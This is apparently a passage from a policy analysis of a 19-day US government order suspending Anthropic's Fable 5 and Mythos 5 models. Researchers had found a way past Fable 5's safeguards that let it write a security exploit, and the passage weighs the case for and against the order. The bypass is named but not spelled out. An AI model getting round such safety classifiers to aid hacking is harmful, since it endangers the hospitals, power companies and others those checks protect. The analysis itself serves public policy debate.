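The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, presumably because it had no reliable way to sort millions of users by nationality. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, that the government's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included".

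The models came back on 1 July, after 19 days, with the added classifier against Amazon's technique. According to a notice on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government lifted the controls, which suggests that partners abroad waited longer.

No other restriction on Fable 5 had such wide spillover. At launch the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions, whereas the suspension stopped all of them. If use had stayed constant, 19 days without the model would have affected as many sessions as the classifiers would have interrupted in

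19 / 0.05 = 380 days.

Users could go back to Opus 4.8 in both cases, so the loss per session was similar in kind. But the suspension also disrupted work that the classifiers had hardly affected, such as ordinary bug-fixing, where Fable 5 had kept nearly all of its lead over Opus 4.8. The damage was limited because the models had been public for only three days, and few companies could have built much around them.

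#### The case for the order

A government that learns of a way past a model's safeguards can't immediately know how extensive the bypass is. Suspending the model can be reversed within weeks, but an attack on a hospital or a power company might be impossible to undo. Withdrawal also works better for a model like Fable 5 than for an open-weight one, because Anthropic runs Fable 5 on its own controlled servers and nobody else has a copy.

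Anthropic had given officials some reason for doubt. When it expanded Glasswing, only days before the launch, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model's hacking skills and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. In the launch post, Anthropic then said the new safeguards were robust enough for general release. Both statements may have been true when Anthropic wrote them, but an outsider could reasonably have wanted more time to check.

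#### The case against it

Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that cutting off access could slow the people who find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Swire added that banks and other critical infrastructure should scan their systems with the best AI available, and that the United States harms its own security if its allies can't do the same. Stokel-Walker warns that companies abroad might turn to weaker tools or Chinese models.

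His examples are only indirect evidence of what defenders stood to lose. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it fixed in Firefox 150, and Cloudflare tested models on its own infrastructure. The order he describes covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Glasswing partners may have kept Mythos Preview. The suspension probably hurt defenders outside Glasswing more, though Fable 5's safeguards had already sent most of their difficult security requests to Opus 4.8.

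Swire compares the order with US policy on encryption in the early 1990s, when the government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Companies had to separate what they could sell at home from what they could sell abroad, until the Clinton administration relaxed many of the rules. The comparison is useful for understanding the harm to allies and American suppliers. It works less well for enforcement, because anyone with a copy of an encryption program could keep using it, whereas Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off.

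The strongest objection is that the bypass may have given attackers almost nothing new. By Anthropic's account, eight other models could complete the one exploit that Fable 5 had written for Amazon's researchers. If so, removing Fable 5 prevented very few attacks of that kind. A short suspension to check this would have been reasonable, but most of the 19 days are harder to justify unless officials had unpublished evidence of a more serious weakness.

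In principle, Anthropic could have made a smaller intervention by sending all programming and security requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready, and leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. This would still have stopped a great deal of innocent programming, because the bypass involved finding and repairing bugs, but lawyers, analysts and physicists could have kept using Fable 5. The order did not allow this, because it restricted users by nationality and not by what they asked.
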